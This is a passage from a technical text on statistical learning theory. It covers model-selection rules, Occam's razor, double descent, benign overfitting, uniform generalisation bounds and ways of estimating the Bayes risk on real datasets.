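Kearns and colleagues compared the methods on a problem simple enough for exact computation. Each object has one feature, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true label alternates between 0 and 1 across 100 intervals of equal width, and noise flips each training label with probability 0.2 in the main experiment. Family c contains the classifiers whose label changes at most c times along the line, and its VC dimension grows linearly with c. An efficient algorithm finds the lowest training error in every family, so optimisation error does not affect the comparison. The researchers measured how often the chosen classifier disagreed with the true pattern, averaging ten trials at each sample size. With 20% noise, the excess error is 0.6 times this disagreement rate.

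They tested three rules.

- **Guaranteed risk minimisation** is Vapnik's version of structural risk minimisation. It minimises R_train + (c/N)(1 + √(1 + R_train·N/c)). Vapnik's original also has a logarithmic factor, to guard against the worst case, but the researchers dropped it because it made the rule uncompetitive.
- **Minimum description length** minimises H(R_train) + H(c/N), where H is the binary entropy. The sum approximates the number of bits per example needed to write down where the label changes and which training examples the classifier gets wrong.
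- **Hold-out** withheld 10% of the examples.

Guaranteed risk minimisation chose too little complexity on small samples. With 500 examples it chose about 40 label changes, and it reached 100 only at about 1,500 examples. The delay comes from the penalty in its formula. The true pattern has a training error of about 0.2, and with 500 examples the penalty adds 0.48. The total of 0.68 is worse than the 0.5 of a classifier that predicts the same label everywhere. With 1,500 examples the total falls to 0.40.

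Minimum description length erred in the other direction, by overfitting. Over a wide range of sample sizes it chose the shortest classifier with zero training error, which has about 0.32N + 36 label changes for N examples. With 500 examples that is about 196 changes, roughly half of them due to noise. Encoding them takes 0.97 bits per example, while encoding the true pattern and its mistakes takes 1.44. With 4,000 examples the true pattern has the shorter encoding, at 0.89 bits against 0.91, and the method switches to a classifier with 100 changes. Its error stayed near 0.2, the noise rate, until that switch. With 40% noise it had still not recovered at 15,000 examples.

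Which bias did more harm depended on the sample size. Below about 1,000 examples, minimum description length had the lowest error, so fitting all the noise did less harm than choosing too few intervals. From about 1,000 to 2,500 examples, guaranteed risk minimisation had the lowest error, far below that of minimum description length. Above that, the three rules had similar errors. Hold-out was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty rule at each sample size and clearly beat each penalty rule where that rule was weak. Its choice of c rose towards 100 faster than under guaranteed risk minimisation, but was noisier and never quite settled, which made it slightly less accurate on large samples. Without label noise, all three rules soon found the right complexity.

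Adjusting the penalties did not help overall. Halving the penalty in guaranteed risk minimisation improved it on small samples, but it then overfitted over a wider range of sample sizes than minimum description length did. Raising the complexity term of minimum description length by a quarter made it choose no label changes until the sample reached nearly 2,000 examples.

### Why no formula in training error and complexity always works

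Kearns and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond these two rules to any rule that minimises an increasing function of both the training error and c/N. For every sample size N, there are two problems such that, on at least one of them, the rule's error exceeds the best available by an amount that does not shrink as N grows.

In the first problem, every true label is 0 and noise flips some of the training labels. The best choice is c = 0, but the training error falls steadily as c increases because the classifier fits more of the noise. In the second problem, the label depends on whether an odd number of the first N/2 bits are 1, and family c contains the same kind of rule for subsets of the first c bits. The training error stays on a plateau until c reaches N/2, where the family first contains the true rule and the error drops to zero.

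To succeed on the second problem, a rule must choose complexity N/2, with no training error, over low complexity, with a training error at the plateau. In the first problem, low complexity gives training errors at least as high as that plateau, and complexity N/2 again brings the training error to zero. The rule must therefore reject low complexity there too, and it fits noise. Hold-out succeeds on both problems because it measures error on new examples, which the extra complexity raises in the first problem and reduces in the second. Kearns and colleagues concede that the second problem is artificial, and each pair of problems has to be tuned to a particular N.

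The theorem allows penalties that use more information from the data than the training error. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, show that any good estimate of a classifier's error yields a data-based penalty. One such penalty is the validation error minus the training error. Another is an estimate of the Rademacher complexity, computed by giving the training points coin-flip labels. In later experiments on the intervals problem, a Rademacher penalty beat both guaranteed risk minimisation and hold-out over a wide range of sample sizes.

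### Does the theory justify preferring simpler families?

Researchers often cite learning theory in support of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. For example, Boutin and Coupkova's *Approximation and generalization properties of the random projection classification method* (2021) suggests using their classifier on any training set that it fits well, because such a simple method should generalise. The bound on the generalisation gap supports treating training error as a fair guide to risk. It doesn't imply that the simple classifier is better than others, and theirs was the worst of three at classifying digits as even or odd.

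One version of the argument measures simplicity by description length. If a classifier's description takes b bits in a fixed code in which no description is the beginning of another, it can have weight 2^(−b), since such weights never sum to more than 1. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between training error and risk is then 0.11 for a 20-bit classifier and 0.50 for a 500-bit one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that another code could give the first classifier 500 bits and the second 20, which would swap the bounds. They conclude that no classifier inherently generalises better than another. Bousquet's lectures, *Statistical Learning Theory*, similarly note that "Simplicity is not absolute". The guarantee comes from fixing the code before seeing the data.

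Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats simplicity as a property of a family of classifiers and measures it by VC dimension, which does not depend on how the classifiers are written down. For training error to be a reliable guide to risk, and for empirical risk minimisation to come close to the best classifier in the family, the VC dimension must be finite and preferably low. But Sterkenburg stresses that this argument covers only estimation error, not approximation error, which depends on what the world is like. Minimising estimation error alone would lead to a family with a single classifier, which leaves nothing to learn.

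Structural risk minimisation does better, because its oracle inequality includes the approximation error. However, the guarantee depends on the list of families, and several critics have concluded that preferring simplicity helps only if the truth is simple. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco compared the bounds for a simple family and a complex one, and found that structural risk minimisation had the better bound when the data came from the simple family, but plain empirical risk minimisation did when they came from the complex one. The philosopher John Norton holds that talk of simplicity stands in for specific background facts, such as which curves are likely in a given field. On that view the argument for preferring simplicity is circular, because it assumes that the world is simple.

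Sterkenburg replies that the bet has more to gain than to lose. With 100 nested families of VC dimensions 1 to 100, the bound for searching the largest family directly is √((100 + ln(1/δ))/N), apart from a common constant. If the best classifier first appears in the family of dimension V, structural risk minimisation replaces the 100 with V + ln 100, or about V + 4.6. Its bound is therefore lower whenever V is 95 or less. With δ = 0.05, it is 44% lower at V = 25 and only 2% higher at V = 100. Someone who has no idea whether the truth is simple therefore still has reason to take the bet.

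This helps little if the truth is complex and the bound for the largest family was already useless. In that case Sterkenburg relies on what can be learned from the procedure's output. If it picks a classifier with low training error from an early family, the penalty is small and the training error is reliable. If the training error is high, or the classifier comes from a late family, the list of families was probably a poor match for the problem and a new one is needed. This is sensible, but the guarantee does not cover the second list unless it is used with fresh data, because the results of the first attempt influenced the choice of list.

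The argument that one *must* trade fit for simplicity is incomplete. Sterkenburg proves that, over a family of infinite VC dimension, plain empirical risk minimisation cannot give the kind of guarantee that structural risk minimisation gives. The proof does not rule out other methods, and Sterkenburg names cross-validation as a possible exception.

Kearns and colleagues combine their theorem with the oracle inequality to obtain almost the same guarantee for hold-out, with (1 − γ)N examples in place of N and a small extra term for comparing the candidates. Yet hold-out has no complexity penalty, so it treats a complex candidate exactly like a simple one with the same held-out error. Someone must still divide the large family into smaller ones and train a classifier in each. The theory thus gives good reason to include simple families among the candidates, but a weaker reason to favour them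 once held-out data are available.

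## Very flexible classifiers that still predict well

Validation and complexity penalties are both ways to find a family of classifiers of intermediate size, large enough to fit the pattern but too small to fit the noise. People who train large neural networks often skip that search and train a network until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. Such a network often predicts better than a smaller one that cannot fit them all. The simplest model that behaves this way is closely related to thresholding after random projection.

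### Random features with fitted weights

Thresholding after random projection draws n directions and discards all but one. In the late 2000s Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed keeping them all and giving each a weight:

1. Draw D directions at random.
2. Project every example on every direction, and apply a fixed curved function, such as a cosine, to each result. Every example becomes a list of D numbers, its random features.
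3. Fit one weight per feature, usually by least squares, and predict class 1 where the weighted sum exceeds 1/2.

This family is much richer than the best of n directions. Its VC dimension can grow in proportion to D, while that of the best of n grows like ln n.

Rahimi and Recht's bound on the excess error is of order 1/√N + 1/√D, which suggests using about as many features as examples. Rudi and Rosasco proved in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016) that far fewer features are enough for least squares with a ridge penalty, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. About √N ln N features give an excess squared error of order 1/√N, the same rate as kernel ridge regression, the limiting method with infinitely many features. With 10,000 examples that is about 900 features, ignoring constants. If the limiting method can represent η exactly, the excess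 classification error is at most twice the square root of the excess squared error, by the earlier bound for thresholding an approximation of η.

Nothing in these results suggests using more features than examples.

### The second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) went past that point in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted random Fourier (cosine) features to 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, without a ridge penalty. When several weight vectors gave the lowest training error, they chose the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution.

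As features were added, the test error first fell and then rose, in the familiar U. At 10,000 features, as many as there were examples, the training error reached zero and the classifier was useless on new digits. Past this interpolation threshold the test error fell again, and it ended below the bottom of the U. The kernel method, which has infinitely many features, did better than the classifier with any finite number. Belkin and colleagues named this shape of error curve double descent, although Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work on simple models from 1989 or earlier.

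The peak occurs because, with as many features as examples, usually only one weight vector fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce the label noise and everything else that the features express poorly. Some combinations of features hardly vary over the training set, so the fit needs very large weights on them, which increase the error on new objects. With more features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. They include the old solution with zero weight on the new features, so the shortest solution cannot get longer. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues measured a (rescaled) length of 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

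Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, derived exact formulas for a regression version whose features are plain projections without a cosine. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 examples with 4,000 inputs, where the signal has ten times the variance of the noise. It gives squared errors in units of the noise variance, so the lowest possible test error is 1, and always predicting zero gives 11.

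| Random features D | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 87.5 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 93.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.8 |

At D = 1,000 the formula gives an infinite test error. This curve has no first descent, because each random projection captures too little of the signal to offset the error added by fitting its weight. Its second descent ends below every earlier point but far above the noise level, so a second descent doesn't guarantee a small excess error.

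Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. With 4,000 images and ten classes, the test error of a network with one hidden layer peaked near 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes. A network with about 50 hidden units has that many parameters. They suggest that researchers had missed the peak because it is narrow and because common practices, such as stopping training early, flatten it. By their count, interpolating the million images and thousand classes of ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, so many networks trained on that data were still below the interpolation threshold.

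### How a classifier can fit wrong labels harmlessly

An interpolating classifier's generalisation gap equals its risk, so the gap is at least the Bayes risk even when the excess error is near zero. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) say that a classifier shows benign overfitting if it interpolates the training data with high probability and its error converges to the Bayes risk.

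A linear example shows how this is possible. The two classes are −1 and 1. An object's 100,000 features equal its class times a fixed vector μ, plus independent standard normal noise in each feature. The squared length of μ is 50, so the classes hardly overlap. Each recorded label is wrong with probability 0.1, so the Bayes risk is 0.10. The training set has 1,000 examples, 100 of them with a wrong label. The weight vector is the sum of the examples labelled 1 minus the sum of those labelled −1, which has the same direction as the result of a single step of gradient descent from zero. An object's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score.

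1. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Each has a squared length of about 100,000, but the inner product of two of them is typically only about 316 either way.
2. Every training example therefore has an almost private direction. For a mislabelled training example, its own term in the weight vector adds about 100,000 to the score in favour of the wrong label. The other 999 examples share only μ with it, and they add about 40,000 in favour of the right one, give or take 11,500. The wrong label wins by about five standard deviations, so the classifier fits all 100 wrong labels.
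3. A new object has no term of its own. The training examples push its score about 40,000 towards the true class, again give or take 11,500. The score has the wrong sign for about one object in 4,000, which gives an excess error of 0.0002.

The wrong labels still reduce the push towards the true class, from 50,000 to 40,000. But the memorised exceptions affect only objects whose noise points the same way as a mislabelled example's, and in 100,000 dimensions there are practically none.

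Adding features can increase the excess error. If μ and the sample stay the same and the number of features rises to a million, the classifier still fits every label, but its excess error is 0.085. With ten million features it is 0.28, because the sum of a thousand noise vectors obscures μ.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a theorem of this kind for the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the training classes by the widest possible margin. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction. Their bound is

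risk ≤ ν + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

where ν is the share of wrong labels, which an adversary may choose. It holds with probability 1 − δ if

- the noise is a rotation of independent features with light tails,
- ν is below a small constant,
- ‖μ‖² is at least of order ln(N/δ), and
- d is at least of order N‖μ‖² and N² ln(N/δ).

For 1,000 examples, the last condition requires about seven million features even if the unstated constant is 1, while the example above needs only 100,000. The bound also does not improve with N, although the exponent in the example is proportional to N‖μ‖⁴/d. Chatterji and Long describe the irrelevant features as slack variables that let the classifier fit wrong labels with limited harm. In their simulation with 100 examples, 5% of them mislabelled, the training error was always zero. The test error first fell and then rose as d increased above 100.

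For noisy labels, the earlier theorems covered only weak signals, with ‖μ‖² far below d/N. A stronger signal makes wrong labels harder to fit. If ‖μ‖² in the example exceeded about 125, the other training examples would together outweigh a mislabelled example's own term, and the maximum-margin classifier would have to give the mislabelled examples much more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that benign overfitting still occurs in this case, and that the form of the error bound changes as the signal grows. They also dropped the assumption of light tails. If the features are uncorrelated and have bounded fourth moments, d must be at least of order N². For correlated features, the number of features matters less than how evenly the variance is spread over many directions, because a few dominant directions would make the noise vectors overlap.

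*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) studies the effect of adding a constant to the score, which most of these theorems leave out. The constant acts as one more feature that every example shares, so the noise vectors become slightly less perpendicular. This makes the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, especially when labels are noisy, but not when the feature noise is equally strong in every direction. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) extends benign overfitting results from linear classifiers to neural networks trained by gradient descent until they interpolate noisy data.

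### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Neil Mallinar and colleagues proposed the names benign, tempered and catastrophic in 2022. As the sample grows, the risk of an interpolating method approaches the Bayes risk in the benign case, the risk of guessing in the catastrophic case, and a value between the two in the tempered case. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and in the earlier example its risk stays at 0.18 however many examples there are, because the mislabelled ones affect about a tenth of new objects. In the benign example the mislabelled examples affect almost no new objects, while at the interpolation threshold they disturb predictions everywhere.

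Tempered overfitting seems to be the common case. *Deep lifts* (2026) reports that interpolating methods typically behave this way on noisy data, and its own guarantee for networks that fit corrupted labels has a floor proportional to the share of corrupted labels. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) proves that when d grows only in proportion to N, interpolating noisy labels leaves an excess error that more data doesn't remove, though interpolating clean labels can still be benign. In its experiments, adding random labels to CIFAR-10 also ended benign overfitting. Stopping early avoided the damage in its linear simulations. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) offers an explanation based on a two-layer convolutional network, in which training fits the correctly labelled examples first and memorises the others only later, when predictions on new data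 get worse.

### Bias and variance can fall together

Geman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that low bias comes with high variance. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer. For each width they trained 50 networks on 50 resampled versions of the training set, and continued long after training accuracy had reached 100%. Both bias and variance fell as width increased on three image data sets, and they still did with a training set of only 100 digits. Neal and colleagues also re-examined the 1992 network experiments and found that the results had not supported the claim. Geman and colleagues had attributed this mismatch to convergence problems.

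Neal and colleagues then split the variance by its source, training 100 networks at each width. As networks got wider, the variance due to the random starting weights and the order of the training examples shrank. The variance due to the choice of training set rose slowly and levelled off. Increasing depth did not produce the same pattern.

These measurements use squared error on the class scores, since misclassification error does not split into bias and variance in the same way. Neal and colleagues took falling bias as a sign that wider networks were more flexible. Brown and Ali's regression trees suggest that this check is imperfect, because their bias reached zero by cancellation. This flaw hardly matters for networks that already fit every label.

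In Rocks and Mehta's model, the variance is infinite at the interpolation threshold but the bias is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that double descent does not contradict the bias-variance decomposition, because the variance can rise sharply near the threshold and shrink again beyond it. The decomposition is an identity, and double descent contradicts only the expectation that variance always grows with model size.

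If variance causes the peak, averaging many fitted networks should flatten it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested this in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, using convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. They compared single networks with an average over networks sampled by a noisy form of gradient descent, which approximates Bayesian averaging. With 20% random labels, the test loss of single networks showed the usual peak, while that of the average showed no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, the best possible loss is ln 10 = 2.303, which a classifier reaches by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10. Near the peak, single networks had a mean loss of 8.659 and the average had a loss of 2.303. These losses are cross-entropies, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. The misclassification error would be 90% for both, as it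 would for any classifier on random labels.

### Where uniform bounds fail, and the replies

For large networks, the usual bounds on the uniform gap are far above 1. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that the bounds may still be useless even if we count only the classifiers that training can produce.

The linear example, this time without wrong labels, shows how. The classifier's risk is about 0.00002 and its training error is zero. Reversing the noise vector of every training example while keeping the class part gives a mirrored sample that is exactly as likely as the original. But on each mirrored example, the classifier's term for that example has the wrong sign and outweighs everything else by about 100,000 to 50,000, so the classifier gets practically the whole mirrored sample wrong.

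Every sample is the mirror image of another, equally likely sample. So for almost any sample, the method could have produced a classifier with a risk near zero and an error near 1 on that sample. The uniform gap is nearly 1 even over the much smaller family of classifiers that the method could produce, while the gap of the classifier it does produce is 0.00002. Nagarajan and Kolter also reported that several bounds based on the size of a network's weights grew as the training set grew, although the measured gap shrank.

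The failure here is harmless, because the training error overstates the risk. The example doesn't rule out a bound that covers only cases where risk exceeds training error, though the usual proofs control both directions at once. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 that one can apply a uniform bound to a simpler stand-in classifier and then bound the difference between it and the original. In 2021 Frederic Koehler and colleagues took the worst case only over predictors that interpolate the data and have small weights. For linear regression with Gaussian features, that was enough to recover known results on benign overfitting. The example therefore shows that the standard method fails, but not that every argument of this type must fail.

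Wilson addresses this with the weighted union bound, using weights based on description length. A network with millions of parameters can then have a tight bound on its generalisation gap if it compresses well after training. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for such a network. For the plain version of the bound to give that figure, a classifier with zero training error on the 50,000 images would have to fit into about 4,000 bits. A million uncompressed 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, which gives a bound of about 15. That is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

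This explains good predictions on clean data better than it explains benign overfitting on noisy data. A classifier that memorises 10% wrong labels needs about 0.47 bits per training example just to record which labels are wrong, so the plain bound on its risk is at least 0.40 however large N is, while its actual risk can be close to 0.10. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks end up more compressible.

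### Did the trade-off break, or was it the wrong axis?

Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, argues that the trade-off is not universal and that textbooks should stop teaching it as if it were. Neal accepts it for nearest neighbours and kernel regression but not for neural network width.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, defend the U-shaped curve, at least outside deep learning. They repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues and found that the horizontal axis combined two separate ways of adding parameters. In the tree experiments, parameters are first added by giving a single tree more leaves and then, once it can grow no further, by adding more trees to an ensemble. The error follows a U or L shape as leaves are added, and only falls as trees are added. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from adding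 leaves to adding trees earlier.

The switch is less obvious in random-feature regression. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than the N examples, the minimum-norm fit equals ordinary least squares on N combinations of those features, which a singular value decomposition finds without using the labels. Adding features beyond that point therefore keeps the number of fitted weights at N and improves only the quality of the combinations.

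They also replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the N training labels, and the effective number is N times the average squared length of the weight vector over new objects. For k nearest neighbours it is N/k. For a single tree with one example per leaf it is N, because the tree copies one label. For an average of ten such trees that copy ten different labels it is N/10, although the average still fits the training set perfectly. When test error is plotted against the effective number, the double descent curve becomes a U.

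Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure excludes double descent by construction. The objection is partly justified, because for fixed weights the effective number of parameters is proportional to the variance of the predictions on new objects, which is part of the test error. They instead measure how much the feature vectors of different objects differ in direction, which does not involve the test error. With their measure, the second descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests. It disappeared for neural networks and gradient boosting, where training changes the features and the largest models were less complex than medium-sized ones. They also noticed that in the original network experiment on digits, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues changed how they set the starting weights.

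*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) uses tree models on genomic data to examine the hypothesis that model complexity has several axes. It proposes that the second descent appears only when a plot combines these axes into one number.

Wilson's position is close to Curth and colleagues' but relies on a preference for some solutions over others instead of counting. A degree-150 polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher coefficients fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise. On this view, flexibility does no harm if the method favours simple solutions among those that fit, and larger networks may favour them more strongly.

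The two sides mostly agree about the experiments but disagree about whether "complexity" should mean what a family can do or what the fitted classifier does. The theorems on the uniform gap are about the family. They remain true for huge networks, whose uniform gap is wide, but a wide uniform gap does not imply a bad classifier. I find the evidence for defining complexity by the fitted classifier stronger for trees and linear models than for deep networks, where Curth and colleagues made no claim and the measure of Allerbo and Schön gives one answer on a few small data sets. Under both definitions, someone who chooses complexity by validation should include candidates well past the interpolation threshold, since a search that stops when the error first rises will miss a second descent.

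### Why the best of n projections need show no second descent

Thresholding after random projection adds candidates only by increasing n, and it has none of the mechanisms that produce a second descent. It selects a classifier by training error alone, without choosing the shortest of many weight vectors or averaging, and more draws don't improve its features.

Suppose that several of the n directions interpolate the training set and that the method keeps the first one it finds, or picks one at random. Since the directions are independent draws, the classifier it keeps is a random draw from all the interpolating ones, and its distribution depends on the training set but not on n. Once the method has found an interpolating direction, trying more directions therefore doesn't change its expected risk, and the curve stays flat instead of descending.

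With noisy labels, the method rarely reaches the interpolation threshold. Fitting even 100 coin-flip labels would take far more projections than anyone could draw, so the whole curve lies to the left of the threshold for any practical n. With well-separated classes, such as Boutin and Coupkova's zeros and ones, 2,000 projections were enough. By the argument above, a million would give about the same test error.

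A different tie-break could change this. If the method kept the interpolating direction with the widest gap between the two classes, each new draw could still replace the current choice with a better one, and the risk might keep falling with n. A vote among all the interpolating directions would add averaging, as in Cannings and Samworth's ensemble.

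## Estimating the Bayes risk on real data

A test set measures a classifier's risk, but its excess error is that risk minus the Bayes risk R*, which depends on the unknown distribution. Without further estimation, we know that R* is at least zero and at most the risk of the best classifier found so far. If that classifier has a risk of 0.10, its excess error could be anything from 0 to 0.10. Several methods are designed to narrow this range.

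### Bounds from the nearest-neighbour error

With unlimited data, the example whose label the nearest-neighbour rule copies lies practically at x itself, so its label and the new object's label are two independent draws with the same probability η(x) of being 1. They differ with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), and the average of this over x is the rule's limiting error r. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that for two classes

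(1 − √(1 − 2r))/2 ≤ R* ≤ r

To see why, let p be the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so that the average of p is R*. The rule errs at x with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p because 1 − p is at least 1/2. Averaging over x gives r ≥ R*, which is the upper limit on R*. The function 2p(1 − p) is concave, so its average r is at most 2R*(1 − R*). Solving this inequality for R* gives the lower limit.

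If r is 0.10, R* lies between about 0.053 and 0.10. R* equals the lower limit when p is the same everywhere. In the earlier example with η = 0.9 for every object, r is 0.18 and the formula gives 0.10, the true Bayes risk. A vote among more neighbours narrows the range. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses Devroye's lower bound on R*, which is the limiting error of k > 2 neighbours divided by 1 + 1/√k. With nine neighbours and a limiting error of 0.10, R* is at least 0.075.

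These results hold only for infinite data. In a finite sample the neighbour is some distance away and has a different η, so the measured error is usually above r. If r is 0.10 but the measured error is 0.20, the formula gives a "lower limit" of 0.113, which is too high because R* cannot exceed r. Renggli and colleagues point out that the sample needed to extrapolate the error to infinite N grows exponentially with the number of features.

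They also found that every estimator they tried needed the raw data to be transformed first, for example by a pretrained network. A transformation can discard information, which may raise the Bayes risk but never lowers it, so this is a second source of upward error. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) describes Snoopy, a system that takes a dataset and a target accuracy, runs many estimators and keeps the lowest estimate. This is reasonable when most of the errors are upward. Snoopy then reports whether the target looks realistic and roughly how many more examples reaching it would take.

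### Soft labels from several annotators

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, do without the features altogether. Suppose someone supplies c = η(x), called a soft label, for each of N objects. Since R* is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), an unbiased estimate is

(1/N) × the sum over all objects of min(c, 1 − c)

With 10,000 objects this is within 0.007 of R* with 95% probability, however many features the objects have.

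η is unknown in practice, so researchers ask m people to label each object and estimate η by the share who chose class 1. The resulting estimate of the Bayes risk is too low on average, for the same reason that a partition's training error is. The bias disappears if a reliable judge marks the likelier class for each object, because one can then average the share of votes for the other class. But this means measuring the Bayes classifier's error on the annotators' labels, which requires knowing what that classifier predicts.

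Ishida and colleagues first applied the method to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 new labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. In all four tasks, a Vision Transformer, then one of the best image classifiers, had a test error below the estimated Bayes risk, which is impossible if both numbers describe the same distribution.

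The researchers at first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set. Its error rose slightly on a version of the test set without near-duplicates of training images, and much more on a freshly collected test set, but it stayed below the estimate. They attribute this to how people labelled the images. CIFAR-10 was labelled by searching the web for class names, shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels and asking people to remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose among ten classes from the shrunken image alone, so they disagreed more. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn from those annotators, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimate.

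For Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes, they collected about 67 labels per image. The estimated Bayes risk for two merged classes was 3.48%, and a standard network had an error of 3.85% against the same annotators' labels. Its excess error is therefore about 0.4 percentage points, or less if the estimate is too low.

They also estimated a Bayes risk for the accept or reject decisions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where it is unclear what the features of a paper would be. They rescaled the reviewers' scores to match the decisions, used them as soft labels, and obtained values between 6.8% (2017) and 9.6% (2022). These figures measure how well average scores predict the decision, not how often the conference misjudges a paper.

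Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the bias from using m annotators shrinks like 1/m for objects with η well away from 1/2 and like 1/√m for objects with η close to it. For classifying animals against artefacts on CIFAR-10H, they bound the bias by 0.0028, whereas the earlier bound was more than 0.4. The new bound assumes that R* is at most 0.0005, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. This assumption is doubtful because the CIFAR-10H labels are harder to predict than the original ones. If the Bayes risk on the CIFAR-10H labels were 0.01, the same formula would give a bound of 0.014.

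### Soft labels that are systematically wrong

Adding annotators doesn't help if all of them are less certain than the process that produced the recorded labels. One remedy is calibration, which adjusts the soft labels until, for example, 80% of objects with a soft label of 0.8 have the recorded label 1.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of R*. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that never overlap, so R* is 0. A soft label of 0.5 for every object is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives an estimate of 0.5. More generally, perfectly calibrated soft labels can group objects with different values of η, and averaging η over a group can raise the estimate but never lower it.

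They prove that one method works if the soft labels put the objects in the right order of η, even if all the values are wrong:

1. Sort the objects by soft label.
2. Take one recorded label, 0 or 1, for each object, and fit a non-decreasing sequence of values to these labels by least squares. This is isotonic regression.
3. Average min(c, 1 − c) over the fitted values.

The error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3). In simulations with 10,000 objects, the estimate stayed very close to the true value as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, it removed most of the overestimate.

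Using a classifier's own predicted probabilities in place of soft labels can make the estimate too low or too high. When Ishida and colleagues put a neural network's probabilities into the formula, the result was usually too low, because such networks are overconfident. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the opposite error in regression, where a model that learns the noise level from data overstates it by including its own systematic error.

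If one class is rare, even a correct Bayes risk is uninformative. When 1% of objects belong to class 1, R* is at most 0.01 whatever the features are, because a classifier that always predicts 0 has an error rate of 0.01. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore estimates the lowest possible balanced error, which is the average of the error rates within the two classes. The estimate is the average of ½ min(c/θ, (1 − c)/(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of class 1.

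### Fitting a distribution whose Bayes risk is computable

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, compute the exact Bayes risk of an approximate distribution. They fit a normalizing flow, a generative model that draws a point from one Gaussian per class and passes it through an invertible neural network to make an image. An invertible map loses no information about the class, so the images have the same Bayes risk as the Gaussians. For two equally common classes with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, that risk is

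R* = Φ(−½ ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀)‖)

For more classes they integrate numerically. The result is the Bayes risk of the flow's images, and nobody knows how far this is from the Bayes risk of real images. The table compares some of their estimates with the lowest published test errors at the time.

| Dataset | Estimated Bayes risk | Lowest published error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
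| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (characters) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

For six of their eleven datasets, including three in the table, the estimate is higher than an error that some classifier had already reached. For CIFAR-10 it is eight times as high, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 10,000 test images. Theisen and colleagues note that the flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly.

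The method is more convincing as a way to create artificial classification problems. Multiplying the covariance by a constant changes how much the classes overlap, so the researchers can generate images with almost any Bayes risk and measure excess error exactly. With 60,000 training images, strong networks came close to the Bayes risk on easy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but their error was well above it on harder versions.

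### Testing the estimators

Renggli and colleagues found a way to test estimators on real data without knowing R*. Their benchmark, FeeBee, replaces each label, with probability ρ, by a class drawn at random. For two classes the Bayes risk then becomes

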